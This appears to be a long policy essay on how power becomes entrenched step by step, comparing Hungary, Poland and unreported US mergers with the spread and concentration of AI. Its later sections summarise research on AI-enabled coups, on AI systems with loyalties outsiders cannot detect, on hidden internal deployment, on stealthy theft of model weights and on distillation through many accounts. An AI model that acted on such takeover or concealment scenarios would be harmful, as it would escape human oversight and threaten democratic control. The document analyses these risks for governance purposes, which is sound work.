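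These results conflict less than they seem to. In a choice between two candidates, rejecting the undemocratic one means accepting the other party. Yeung's respondents could remove the governor without being told who would replace him, so they gave up little by doing so. Luo and Przeworski's model predicts this difference, because its voters tolerate subversion when the alternative is much worse. Yeung's experiment therefore shows that party loyalty doesn't always protect a leader. It can't measure how much protection loyalty gives, because Democrats and Republicans never judged a governor from the opposing party.

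In Clayton's experiment, knowing how the party later used the law reduced support by about 11 percentage points, but whether the party was the respondent's own mattered far more. When their own party was responsible, support for the law, or for its later use, was 25 to 28 points higher among Democrats and 44 to 45 points higher among Republicans. Democrats saw about as much of a threat in their own party's action as in the same action by Republicans, so a failure to recognise the danger does not explain their greater support. Republicans did see less of a threat when their own party acted, and Clayton found a similar gap among Democrats in her second experiment.

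In these American surveys, partisanship explains more of people's tolerance than a failure to recognise early steps does. But the two are hard to separate, because party loyalty also affects what people recognise as a threat. Hostility towards the other party may matter less than this suggests, since Yeung found that a one-standard-deviation increase in it made people only two to five percentage points more likely to stand by the governor throughout. Independents were especially slow to turn against a governor who began with the most severe action, perhaps because they agreed with his policies, though Yeung could not establish the reason. In Hungary, supporters of the government and of the opposition responded to the lessons in much the same way, but they may still judge their leaders by different standards.

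All these experiments probably understate how often people fail to notice a change at all. The researchers described each step in a few sentences to people who were paying attention, then immediately asked what they thought. Outside a survey, people would have to notice the step among other news and remember the earlier ones. Failing to notice may matter more for control over AI than for elections. Although few voters have any party loyalty at stake when a ministry changes its AI supplier, most won't hear about the change.

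## Where power was entrenched step by step, who noticed and what could be undone?

In Hungary and Poland, elected governments entrenched themselves through laws that anyone could read. European bodies objected within a year, but their warnings failed. In the United States, companies bought competitors in deals that regulators had the power to act against but usually never heard about. We cannot learn from these cases how often entrenchment goes entirely unnoticed, because nobody would have documented it.

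### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally won 68% of the seats in Hungary's parliament with about 53% of the vote. Two-thirds of the seats is enough to change the constitution, so they needed no other party's consent for what followed.

| When | What the government did | Why it was hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2010 | Barred the Constitutional Court from reviewing most budget and tax laws, and set up a media council made up of Fidesz nominees | Council members had nine-year terms |
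| April 2011 | Passed a new constitution without opposition votes or a referendum | Many ordinary subjects moved into laws that only a two-thirds majority could change |
| Late 2011 | Cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, redrew the districts and abolished the second round of voting | A divided opposition could no longer unite behind one candidate between rounds |
| January 2012 | Lowered judges' retirement age from 70 to 62 | Nearly a tenth of judges had to leave, and others took their posts |

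The first authoritative warning came in March 2011, ten months after Orbán took office. The Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, criticised how the government was drafting the constitution. In June it criticised the finished text and warned that elections would matter less if a government put more subjects beyond the power of a simple majority to change. The commission identified this central mechanism of entrenchment before most of the steps in the table took effect.

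The Venice Commission can only give advice. The European Union can suspend a member's voting rights, but only after all the other governments agree that it has seriously and persistently broken the Union's basic values. The European Parliament asked them to begin this process against Hungary in September 2018, but by then Poland's government was ready to block it. Haggard and Kaufman write in *The Anatomy of Backsliding* that both governments skilfully used ambiguity to avoid European censure. Hungarian officials could often point to another democracy with a similar rule. The comparison might be fair for a single rule, but it ignored the rules' combined effect.

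The EU's Court of Justice could give binding orders, but it ruled on particular laws. In November 2012 it found that Hungary's sudden cut in judges' retirement age was illegal age discrimination. The government offered the judges reinstatement or compensation, but by then other people held many of the senior posts, so the government kept much of what it had gained.

Withholding money worked better. In December 2022 EU governments froze €6.3 billion of Hungary's funding because of the risk of corruption, and the European Commission held back further funds. In 2023 Hungary passed a law that strengthened the National Judicial Council, a body of judges that oversees how politicians and court presidents run the courts. This was a real concession, but it came about twelve years after the first warning.

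Hungarian voters could have acted sooner. Fidesz won about 54% of the vote in 2022 against a united opposition, so many people either supported what it had done or cared more about something else. The result doesn't show how they would have voted if the news had been more balanced. The electoral rules also magnified Fidesz's support, giving it two-thirds of the seats in 2014 with about 45% of the vote.

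On 12 April 2026 Fidesz lost to Tisza, a centre-right party led by Péter Magyar, which won a two-thirds majority of its own. Five months earlier, Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, had listed Hungary among the countries where democracy had "collapsed entirely". He also wrote that Poland's ruling party, unlike Hungary's, had failed to make a democratic change of government impossible. The election showed that Orbán's hold on office had not passed the point of no return, although a specialist had good reason to think it had. Electoral rules that reward the largest party had helped Fidesz for years and presumably helped Tisza in 2026.

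### What Hungary's new government has undone

Tisza used its majority quickly. In June 2026 it limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past years, which bars Orbán from returning, according to *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) by the Polish research institute OSW. On 13 July parliament voted by 139 to six, with Fidesz boycotting, to end the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz lawmakers had elected in 2024. Dawn's *Hungary’s parliament okays amendment to oust president* reports that the same amendment set an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which required the court's head, an Orbán ally, to retire. The amendment also gave the court back its power to review budget laws, as Lidovky.cz's *Maďarský prezident podepsal svůj konec ve funkci* (2026) notes. Fidesz had removed that power almost sixteen years before, in one of its earliest steps.

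Sulyok could have refused to sign, but Magyar had threatened to impeach him if he did. He signed within the week. The Irish Times' *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026) reports that he said he had no choice because he respected the letter of the law.

Much of the old system, including Orbán's constitution, was still in place in December. Portfolio's *Nyilvános az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló társadalmi egyeztetés* (2026) reports that András Zs. Varga, whom the Fidesz parliament elected president of the supreme court for nine years in 2020, was still in office, though six members of the National Judicial Council considered him unworthy of the post and the country's president had received a request to remove him. The government had only just published a bill on how to prepare a new constitution. It would write the text itself, a 40-member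 body would comment on it, and voters would decide in a referendum. The governing party would nominate ten of the 40 members, other parties ten, and legal, academic and civil society organisations the rest. The bill sets no deadline, but Magyar hopes for a referendum in 2027, according to *Magyar announces start of drafting new Hungarian constitution* by TASS, Russia's state news agency.

Between 2009 and 2023, Hungary's score for liberal democracy fell by 58% on an index from V-Dem, a research institute that asks experts to rate countries' institutions. KEFiM, a Greek liberal think tank, estimates that Hungary could regain about three-quarters of the lost ground in eight to ten years if it makes the right reforms in the right order, according to a Greek news report, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΚΕΦΙΜ* (2026). This scenario is optimistic and comes from an organisation that promotes those reforms,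 yet the recovery would still take more than half as long as Fidesz was in power.

The study also argues that Magyar's government should be judged by whether it limits its own power. A majority that can remove a president and bar a rival from office in its first months can repair institutions quickly, but it could use the same methods to entrench itself. Sulyok asked the Venice Commission to assess the amendment that removed him. The term limit does bind Magyar as well as Orbán, and a referendum would let voters accept or reject the new constitution, a choice they did not have in 2011.

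### Poland after 2015

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) entrenched itself less deeply than Fidesz, but its successors have had more trouble undoing its changes. PiS won 51% of the seats in the lower house in October 2015, too few to amend the constitution, so it passed ordinary laws and changed who held important offices.

In Poland, the Law and Justice party (PiS) began with the Constitutional Tribunal, which can strike down laws. In December 2015 the new parliament chose judges for the Tribunal, including three for seats that the previous parliament had lawfully filled. President Andrzej Duda, who came from PiS, swore them in. In December 2017 parliament gave itself the power to choose most members of the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges throughout the country. Judges had previously chosen those members.

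The European Commission opened an inquiry in January 2016, two months after the PiS government took office. In March the Venice Commission warned that crippling the Tribunal would undermine democracy, human rights and the rule of law, but PiS went ahead.

One outside intervention did work. In July 2018 PiS tried to retire more than a third of the Supreme Court's judges by lowering their retirement age from 70 to 65, much as Hungary had done. In October, before its final judgment, the EU's Court of Justice issued an interim order to let the judges return, and Poland complied within weeks. The judges in Hungary had waited up to ten months for a ruling, while colleagues moved into their posts. Both governments had used a similar method and broken the law in similar ways, so the faster order probably explains part of the difference in outcome.

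The court could not undo the capture of the Tribunal or the judicial council in the same way. V-Dem scores the independence of high courts from 0 to 4, and Kaufman reports that Poland's score fell from 3.65 to 0.99 under PiS. Hungary's fell from 3.10 to 0.87 under Fidesz. A bare majority was evidently enough to capture the courts.

PiS lost its majority in October 2023, and a coalition led by Donald Tusk took office in December. The coalition had 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house, short of the 276 it needed to override a veto by President Duda, whose term ran until August 2025. In 2024 parliament passed bills to reform the judicial council and the Tribunal. Duda signed neither and sent both to the Tribunal for review, so judges whose positions were in dispute could rule on the bill that would have replaced them.

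Kaufman describes how PiS appointees on the Tribunal and the judicial council blocked attempts to lift earlier restrictions on civil liberties and to enforce rulings of the EU's courts. PiS appointees also kept control of the National Broadcasting Council. More than 2,000 judges owed their posts to the politicised judicial council, and removing them all would have cast doubt on the cases they had decided. The government could sometimes get round these obstacles. In December 2023 it used its rights as the owner of public television to replace its managers, bypassing the media body that PiS had created to appoint them. This worked quickly, but even some critics of PiS doubted that it was legal.

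In June 2025 Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS backed, won the presidency by 51% to 49%, which left the veto with an opponent of the government for another five years. Poland's liberal democracy score fell from 0.82 in 2014 to 0.44 in 2023, then rose to 0.62 by 2024. By that measure, the country regained just under half of the loss soon after the change of government and before most of the legal repairs.

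Most of the protections Fidesz had built could be removed with a two-thirds majority in parliament, which Tisza happened to win. In Poland, the obstacles came from a president, a tribunal and a judicial council with different terms, so no single election could replace them all. A new government therefore needs to know which rules protect the old arrangement, because the total damage is a poor guide to how easily it can start repairs.

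### American mergers that nobody had to report

Regulators did not know about mergers as they were happening, and a completed merger is hard to undo because the companies combine their staff, factories and customers. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, recalls that after El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, the government's challenge took 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times. Companies learned to complete mergers quickly and then draw out the litigation. Congress responded in 1976 with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which makes companies tell the government about large mergers and wait before completing them.

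In February 2001 Congress raised the threshold for reporting a merger from about $15 million to $50 million. Smaller mergers that harmed competition remained illegal, and antitrust agencies could still challenge them, but the agencies now had to learn about them some other way. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) used this change to study what companies do when they don't have to report a merger.

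Wollmann compared mergers that the change exempted from reporting with larger ones that companies had to report both before and after it. The yearly averages come from his online appendix (2018), except for the last row, which is calculated from the two rows above it.

| Average per year | Newly exempt, 1994–2000 | Newly exempt, 2002–2011 | Always reportable, 1994–2000 | Always reportable, 2002–2011 |
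|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications to the government | 1,732 | 5 | 1,240 | 950 |
| Mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 | 286 | 250 |
| Investigations per 100 mergers | 7.5 | 0.8 | 18.6 | 19.7 |

The investigation rate fell tenfold for newly exempt mergers but hardly changed for larger ones. The number of mergers fell in both groups, so the table alone doesn't show whether companies took advantage of the exemption.

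To find out, Wollmann separated mergers between companies in the same industry, which are more likely to reduce competition, from all others. If companies had feared investigation before 2001, mergers between competitors should have risen relative to other mergers after the change, but only among deals that no longer had to be reported. Excluding deals above $150 million, competitor mergers rose by 293 a year relative to other mergers in the newly exempt group, and by 58 in the group that always had to be reported. Subtracting the 58, to remove whatever was encouraging competitors to merge regardless of deal size, leaves 235 extra mergers a year. With the biggest deals included, the estimate is 324.

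The old reporting rule had therefore both revealed mergers and deterred companies from attempting some of them. Removing it made each merger harder to see and encouraged companies to attempt more.

Companies also seem to have hidden deals on purpose. *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, a later paper by Wollmann, looks at the roughly 60% of deals whose price the companies never published. Before 2001, the number of these deals rose and fell along with the number of deals with a published price. By 2011, it had increased by nearly 50% relative to them. Lawyers had warned clients that announcing a merger could alert authorities who might otherwise miss it. After the change, software companies bought over 2,500 firms in their own industry at undisclosed prices, more than companies in any other industry did.

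Stapp accepts that the rule affected which mergers companies attempted, but objects that Wollmann did not show the extra mergers did harm. The industry categories are often much broader than the markets companies compete in, so two "competitors" may sell different things or operate in different states. The agencies blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change and nine after, too few to show whether they would have stopped many of the extra ones. Wollmann had acknowledged that he could not weigh the costs against the savings from less paperwork.

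Wollmann's later study of dialysis clinics, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers part of this objection. Its abstract reports that mergers exempt from reporting almost completely avoided enforcement, increased concentration, and reduced the quality of care as measured by hospitalisation and deaths. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week and can't travel far, so a small acquisition can remove their only alternative. The harm may be less general than this suggests, because average price increases after hospital mergers seem to be similar whether or not the mergers were reported.

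The agencies knew that notifications had collapsed, because they published the numbers every year, but they couldn't see which mergers were going unreported. Wollmann could count them only because a commercial database had collected business announcements, and his first results appeared about 17 years after the change. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the five largest technology companies to disclose a decade of acquisitions, many of which they had never had to report. But Congress has not restored the old threshold. The current one rises with national income and is now about $134 million.

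### What sixteen countries have in common

Haggard and Kaufman studied sixteen cases of democratic backsliding, including Hungary and Poland. In fourteen of them, the ruling party and its partners controlled the legislature and used it to weaken the courts and other independent bodies. The exceptions were the United States during Donald Trump's first term and Brazil.

Kaufman compares a longer list of 22 backsliding countries with 13 where a leader who might have undermined democracy failed to do so. The second group is needed to judge whether control of the legislature caused the decline, since such control may be just as common where democracy held. The ruling party or its coalition had a majority of seats in 20 of the 22, but in only three of the 13. The comparison is rough, because popular leaders win more seats and may also face weaker resistance for other reasons. It does suggest that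 a parliament that can block a leader protects a country better than warnings do.

In *Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman give more weight to people's failure to notice. They argue that citizens often can't see what is happening until it is too late to respond. As an example, they ask when Turkey's leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, became an autocrat, and offer 2007, 2011 and 2014 as possible answers. But people who can't agree on the date may still have noticed every step, so the example is better evidence that opponents lacked a shared threshold for autocracy than that they lacked information.

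Having such a line in the constitution sometimes helped. Kaufman reports that disputes over term limits were pivotal in removing leaders in Bolivia, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador and Zambia. In Venezuela and Nicaragua, rulers set the limits aside and stayed. Hungary's new term limit for prime ministers will give a future opposition a similar line to defend, if it is strong enough to do so.

While a would-be autocrat is still weak, other parties have many ways to keep him out of power but little reason to cooperate with each other, since the threat is unclear. By the time the threat is obvious, he has more to offer potential allies and his opponents have fewer options. Waiting for better evidence therefore makes him harder to stop, even when people are watching closely.

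Countries have usually recovered only partly after such leaders leave. Kaufman lists twelve countries where they had left office by 2024. Only Brazil, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador and Moldova had returned to at least their earlier democracy scores, though North Macedonia had come very close. Some of the shortfall has other causes, such as the war in Ukraine, but Poland, South Korea and the United States all remained well below their earlier high scores.

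### Was the problem detection, agreement or power?

The delays in Hungary, Poland and the US merger case differ so much that a single explanation is unlikely to cover them.

| Case | First important step | First authoritative warning | First response that changed something | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Late 2010 | March 2011 | EU funding freeze, December 2022 | Government voted out after 16 years; repair under way |
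| Poland | December 2015 | January 2016 | EU court order, October 2018 | Government voted out after eight years; repair partly blocked |
| US mergers | February 2001 | Wollmann's working paper, 2018 | Orders to technology companies, February 2020 | Deals mostly stand; threshold higher than before |

In Hungary and Poland, the relevant experts noticed the problem within months. The Venice Commission had no power to stop it, and the EU governments that did could not agree to act. At home, voters who disliked the changes had to persuade others who knew about them and still supported the government. Better detection might have changed some of those voters' minds, but it would not have given the Venice Commission a veto or removed the EU's requirement for unanimity.

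The agencies had legal authority to challenge the mergers but did not detect them. In 2020, according to *Stealth Mergers* (2024), they investigated about 8.4% of the reported mergers that were less than $50 million above the reporting threshold. They would probably have looked into some of the unreported deals just below it too, if they had known about them.

Gradual entrenchment therefore doesn't always escape notice. A government that entrenches itself by law has to publish the law, so specialists can read it, but private companies can take steps that no official ever sees. Control over AI could grow in both ways, though much of it would come from purchases, contracts and internal decisions, which are more like the mergers. Governments can also keep their AI policies private, as the White House did with its framework for testing advanced models.

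### What might be different with AI

Speed could make AI harder to deal with than the European cases. A faster change is easier to see in any one reading but leaves fewer readings before it is too late. In the example of the newspaper tracking a government's reliance on one AI company, the point of no return came in month 10. If reliance grew ten times as fast, that point would come in month 1, and the newspaper would have time for about one monthly reading. The newspaper could measure every day, but courts and parliaments can't easily work ten times as fast. The EU needed almost three years to find a measure that worked against Poland and twelve to find one that worked against Hungary.

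Hungary and Poland also belonged to the European Union, whose courts they had agreed to obey and whose money they wanted. A leading AI company, or the government of a country that has one, may have no similar organisation above it. Its customers and trading partners could put pressure on it, but they might depend on its systems more than it depends on them.

The most important difference may be how much a ruler needs other people. After sixteen years in power, Orbán still needed voters to support him, officials to count the votes and a state apparatus that would keep obeying him if he lost. Sulyok signed the amendment that ended his own presidency. If AI could replace soldiers and clerks, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, a later ruler might need far fewer people who could make such choices.

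Automation could also make some entrenchment easier to undo. Poland's government could not dismiss the judges its predecessor had appointed, because they had legal protection and careers to defend. An AI system has no term of office, so a new minister could replace it on the first day if the ministry had another supplier or enough staff who still knew how to do the work.

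## Can proliferation be gradual, and can power be seized suddenly?

Power became concentrated gradually in Hungary and Poland, while publishing a model's weights spreads AI suddenly. But AI can also spread gradually, and a group could use it to take power in a day. Speed doesn't determine visibility, since a thief might copy a model within hours and never be noticed.

| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
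| Spread of AI | Everyone can see a developer publish weights, but perhaps nobody sees a thief copy them | Researchers can see training get cheaper and chips reach more countries, but not when this becomes dangerous |
| Concentration of power | Companies usually announce a large merger before it takes effect; a coup may become visible only when it is too late to stop | Single contracts and laws are often public, but their combined effect is hard to see; a company can hide how it uses its best models |

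### How AI spreads without a release

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the weights where anyone could download them. The leak had much the same effect as a deliberate public release and was just as easy to see.

A thief who keeps the weights private leaves far less evidence. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the size of the leading open models' weights at about one terabyte. Copying that much over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. At a hundredth of that speed, it takes about nine days, but the transfer is harder to notice among a large company's other traffic.

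Other developers can also copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a hosted model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that other developers had distilled its Claude models. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the provider holds the records and has a commercial interest in the dispute. Even the provider has to guess what its customers intend. If a developer collects ten million answers in a month through 20,000 accounts, each account asks about 17 questions a day, as an ordinary customer might. A provider that notices the pattern can block the accounts, but the developer keeps the answers it has already collected.

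Developers can also catch up without copying a published or stolen model, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that training requires. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a group with a thousandth of the computing power needed to train a dangerous model today could train it in anywhere from 20 months to a little over six years, which makes the date hard to predict.

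Chips spread gradually too. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, but even a small untracked share can become a large number of chips as the total grows. Suppose governments know the location of 99% of 500,000 AI chips. The other 5,000 are too few to train a leading model, which Barnett says may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. If the total grows to ten million and governments still know where 99% of them are, 100,000 are missing. Whether that is enough depends partly on whether developers can train one model on chips scattered over many sites, a technique that companies are improving. Smuggled chips are especially hard to count because they often leave no formal records.

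### The closing window

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided it had become too dangerous. He considers a plan in which they ban training runs above a certain amount of computing, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and restrict research that would help developers evade the ban. Countries would also verify each other's compliance. People could keep using existing models, provided none was catastrophically dangerous. He counts both models that could cause a catastrophe directly and models that could help build a catastrophically dangerous successor.

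The plan concentrates on training because training a model is easier to detect than running one. A model that takes tens of thousands of chips to train may run on only a few. Deleting a dangerous model after training would not solve the problem, because training produces many copies and the developer could secretly keep one. Even an honest government could not prove to a rival that every copy was gone. For countries that need such proof, the point of no return may therefore come when someone trains the model, before any release or theft.

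Barnett identifies 15 developments that could make the plan harder or impossible, and rates how reversible each one is.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | – | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Developers evading the monitoring of chips |
| Limits on training | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer reasoning when a model runs | Training across many small sites; failure of research restrictions | – |
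| Dangerous models | Developing them; releasing them; releasing models that can survive and copy themselves without human help | – | – |
| Politics | – | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal to allow international verification; lack of enforcement |

These are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that we can't reliably tell how permanent an error is from how visible it is. A public release is almost impossible to reverse, and it happens on a known day. The spread of better algorithms is also almost impossible to reverse, because people can't unlearn them, but it happens gradually through many papers and private experiments. A government that waits for a dramatic event before acting could lose its ability to restrain AI without such an event ever happening.

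The developments also reinforce each other. Better algorithms reduce the number of hidden chips a developer needs, and poor tracking increases the number it can get. If enough states refuse inspections, the others may be unwilling to restrain their own companies. A government that assessed each development separately might find them all tolerable and still be unable to carry out the plan.

Barnett finds no clear points of no return for these pathways. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do. There is also no reliable way to measure whether a model is capable enough to start dangerous AI development by itself. He concludes that governments should act early, because they may recognise a threshold only after crossing it.

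How convincing this is depends on how much harm acting early would do. Suppose a year of precautions does 1 unit of harm, losing the ability to restrain AI would do 200, and the precautions are certain to work. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of losing that ability during the year is below 0.5%, and nobody can confidently put it that low. But if the precautions do 50 units of harm, waiting makes sense unless the chance is above 25%. Uncertainty therefore supports precautions that do little harm much more strongly than a halt to AI development. Barnett recommends such precautions, including stronger chip tracking, better ways to monitor what chips are doing, mandatory reports on AI capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and talks between the United States and China.

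Some of his proposals may be riskier than he allows for, because they could help concentrate power. He wants to keep chip production in few places and encourage small customers to rent computing from large cloud companies instead of buying chips. Both would make chips easier to track but also make customers more dependent on a few suppliers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent an extreme concentration of power. The two aims are partly compatible, since a few closely monitored factories could be in several democracies, but a government pursuing only one could make the other harder to achieve.

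### Is the influence of AI companies reversible?

Barnett rates company influence as reversible without explaining why, but the rating is plausible for now. Companies can fund the losing side in an election, fall behind competitors or provoke new laws. In June 2026 Anthropic had to switch off two of its models because of a letter from the US Commerce Department, so it was still subject to government control.

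His account of influence gives reasons to doubt that the rating will last. He expects AI companies to become richer, lobby against restraint and possibly use their own systems to sway public opinion. He cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. He also says company influence worsens society's dependence on AI, which he rates as difficult to reverse. Greater dependence would presumably give companies more influence in turn, since a government that can't function without a supplier is less able to punish it.

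Temporary influence can have permanent effects. Suppose a company persuades legislators to reject a limit on open-weight releases, then loses all its influence in a scandal two years later. The legislators can then pass the limit, but they can't recall dangerous weights that someone published in the meantime.

There are already signs that companies can affect the enforcement of rules about AI chips. The New York Times' *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reports that officials transferred an investigation to the Justice Department after a top Nvidia executive contacted the Commerce Department. The investigation concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was buying advanced Nvidia chips. The contact may not have caused the transfer, and the Justice Department could still pursue the case. But if companies can weaken the agencies that would restrain them,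 their influence is reversible only while enough officials remain independent of them.

### How a small group could take power suddenly

More groups could become able to build a model as good as today's best, even as fewer can afford to build the most advanced one. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) reports that the cost of developing a leading model is growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing needed to match a given level of performance is falling threefold a year. If these trends continue and the price of computing stays the same, a leading model in two years will cost about six times as much as today's, but matching today's will cost only a ninth as much.

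Davidson and colleagues examine what a few people could do if their AI were much better than everyone else's. They consider AI that surpasses leading human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with systems that obey only him. AI systems might also have loyalties that outsiders fail to detect. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to gain more power.

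In one scenario, a company automates AI research and then most other work, and uses the income to build factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of small drones, which attack military and political leaders. In another scenario, a president and a few senior officials keep the best hacking systems to themselves. When the legislature opposes him, the president uses these systems to disable some military robots and take over others.

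Neither plan requires control of a whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that 10 soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. These coups worked partly because other forces did not intervene. Soldiers may fear bloodshed, believe that resistance is hopeless or not understand what is happening until it is too late. Hackers who could also disable the forces most likely to resist might need even fewer supporters.

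A coup and the publication of model weights both happen on a specific date, but by then it may be too late to act. Useful warning would have to come from the preparations. Some would probably be visible, such as a plan to replace soldiers with robots or a law that gives one official command of them. Others could stay secret, such as a search for weaknesses in military software. Davidson and colleagues argue that building an army has traditionally been hard to hide because it takes many people a long time. AI could reduce both the time needed and the number of people who might reveal the effort.

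A gradual seizure of power can also be hard to distinguish from a sudden one. Davidson and colleagues describe a leader who centralises AI development, wins elections with AI-designed campaigns, and uses AI to watch and sue opponents. He then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign country and assumes emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, few people can stop him. The dissolution has a clear date, but it completes a process that began years earlier.

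All these scenarios require AI much more capable than the systems available when Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025. Established democracies rarely experience coups, and armed forces have strong reasons to test the weapons they buy. Davidson and colleagues think having a sole leading developer would increase the danger significantly, though competition among several would not remove it. They argue most convincingly that past coups may be a poor guide once machines can do the work of soldiers and staff, but they don't establish how likely AI-enabled coups are.

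### Power behind closed doors

A company could also gain a decisive lead without using force or selling its best model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The developer might use the system to improve its next one, which would then help build another. The company furthest ahead would gain the most from this process, so its lead could grow. It might also stop offering its best models to customers, to avoid helping competitors or revealing what the models can do.

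Suppose a company uses each model internally for four months before releasing it. At the usual pace, outsiders see a model four months out of date. Davidson and colleagues report an estimated 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. The public model could then be three years behind the internal one, about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Measurements of the lag between open and closed models would miss this gap because they compare only models that outsiders can test.

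It is less certain whether this could happen unnoticed. A company needs chips and electricity to run millions of copies of a model, and outsiders can observe data centres. Investors might also question the income it would give up by withholding its best product. But these signs would show that the company was using a lot of computing, not how capable its systems were or what it was using them for.

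Laws can apply to some of this activity. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed laws in the United States and the European Union. In most cases, they thought that "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. But a regulator might not interpret a law this way, or might not learn what to investigate. Davidson and colleagues noted in April 2025 that companies were not required to tell the public what their internally deployed models could do, although some had voluntarily committed to sharing such information.

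Stix and colleagues warn that a company could accumulate power undetected and disrupt democracy, either gradually or abruptly. They acknowledge that outsiders know little about internal deployment, so their argument rests on incentives, not on evidence that any company has done this. Competition and theft could both erode a company's lead. Davidson and colleagues note that more groups now train models near the frontier and that cheaper methods may help others catch up. Competitors or governments might also steal the leader's weights. Such theft could limit a company's secret accumulation of power, but it would also give the thieves dangerous capabilities.

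### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Some steps towards concentration are as public as any release. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, where many developers publish their weights, for $12.93 billion, as Taha (2026) reported in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*. Nvidia has more than half the market for AI data-centre chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Hugging Face has over 18 million users and more than three million models. The purchase would give the leading seller of AI chips control of a major channel for distributing open-weight models.

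Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. Social media commenters objected that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make models run fastest on its own hardware, The Indian Express reported. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out that Nvidia would also learn which models are becoming popular and what data customers download. That information could help it plan products before its rivals notice the demand. According to HotHardware's *It's Official*, Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, had called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

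Whether a company keeps a promise also depends on who runs it. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reported that this led to questions about Nvidia's support for open-source AI. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face still needed regulatory approval and that the companies hoped to complete it in the first half of 2027.

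Regulators therefore had months to examine the deal before it took effect. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the Justice Department asked whether Nvidia would gain control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, and how it might use the platform to harm rivals. The report relies on two unnamed sources and says the inquiry may lead to no action. But authorities can stop a merger. The Legal 500's *Global M&A Trends* (2026) describes how a US court permanently blocked a purchase by Henkel, which makes construction adhesives, and how 12 states challenged a film-company merger after federal officials had finished reviewing it.

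The Hugging Face purchase is one of several deals that could strengthen Nvidia's position. In 2024 the European Commission agreed to review Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers manage AI computing. According to Profit by Pakistan Today's *Nvidia’s $700 million Run:ai acquisition faces EU antitrust scrutiny* (2024), the deal fell below the EU's usual revenue threshold, but Italy's competition authority had asked for the review. Nvidia had earlier abandoned its attempt to buy the chip designer Arm. In 2025 it bought SchedMD, whose software helps run supercomputers. It also licensed technology from the chip company Groq and hired Groq's engineers.

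NDTV reports that the Justice Department has examined several of these deals together with Nvidia's sales practices, which makes the department more likely to notice their combined effect, though it may still not act. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, found that authorities in the United States, Britain, the European Union, France, South Korea and China had opened inquiries into Nvidia, but that these had largely stalled. She argues that governments' ambitions to build their own AI infrastructure could undermine the inquiries further. A government that wants more of Nvidia's chips has a reason to avoid a fight with the company, even if it sees what Nvidia is doing.

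### Public acts, gradual changes and secrets

Visibility therefore depends mainly on whether a change comes from a public act or happens cumulatively or in secret. It doesn't reliably distinguish proliferation from concentration. Outsiders can see a major merger more easily than a theft of weights, and they can date a coup more easily than the moment when dangerous training became affordable. A typical open-weight release is still easier to observe than a typical series of contracts, but that is because the release is a single public act, while the effects of the contracts build up over time.

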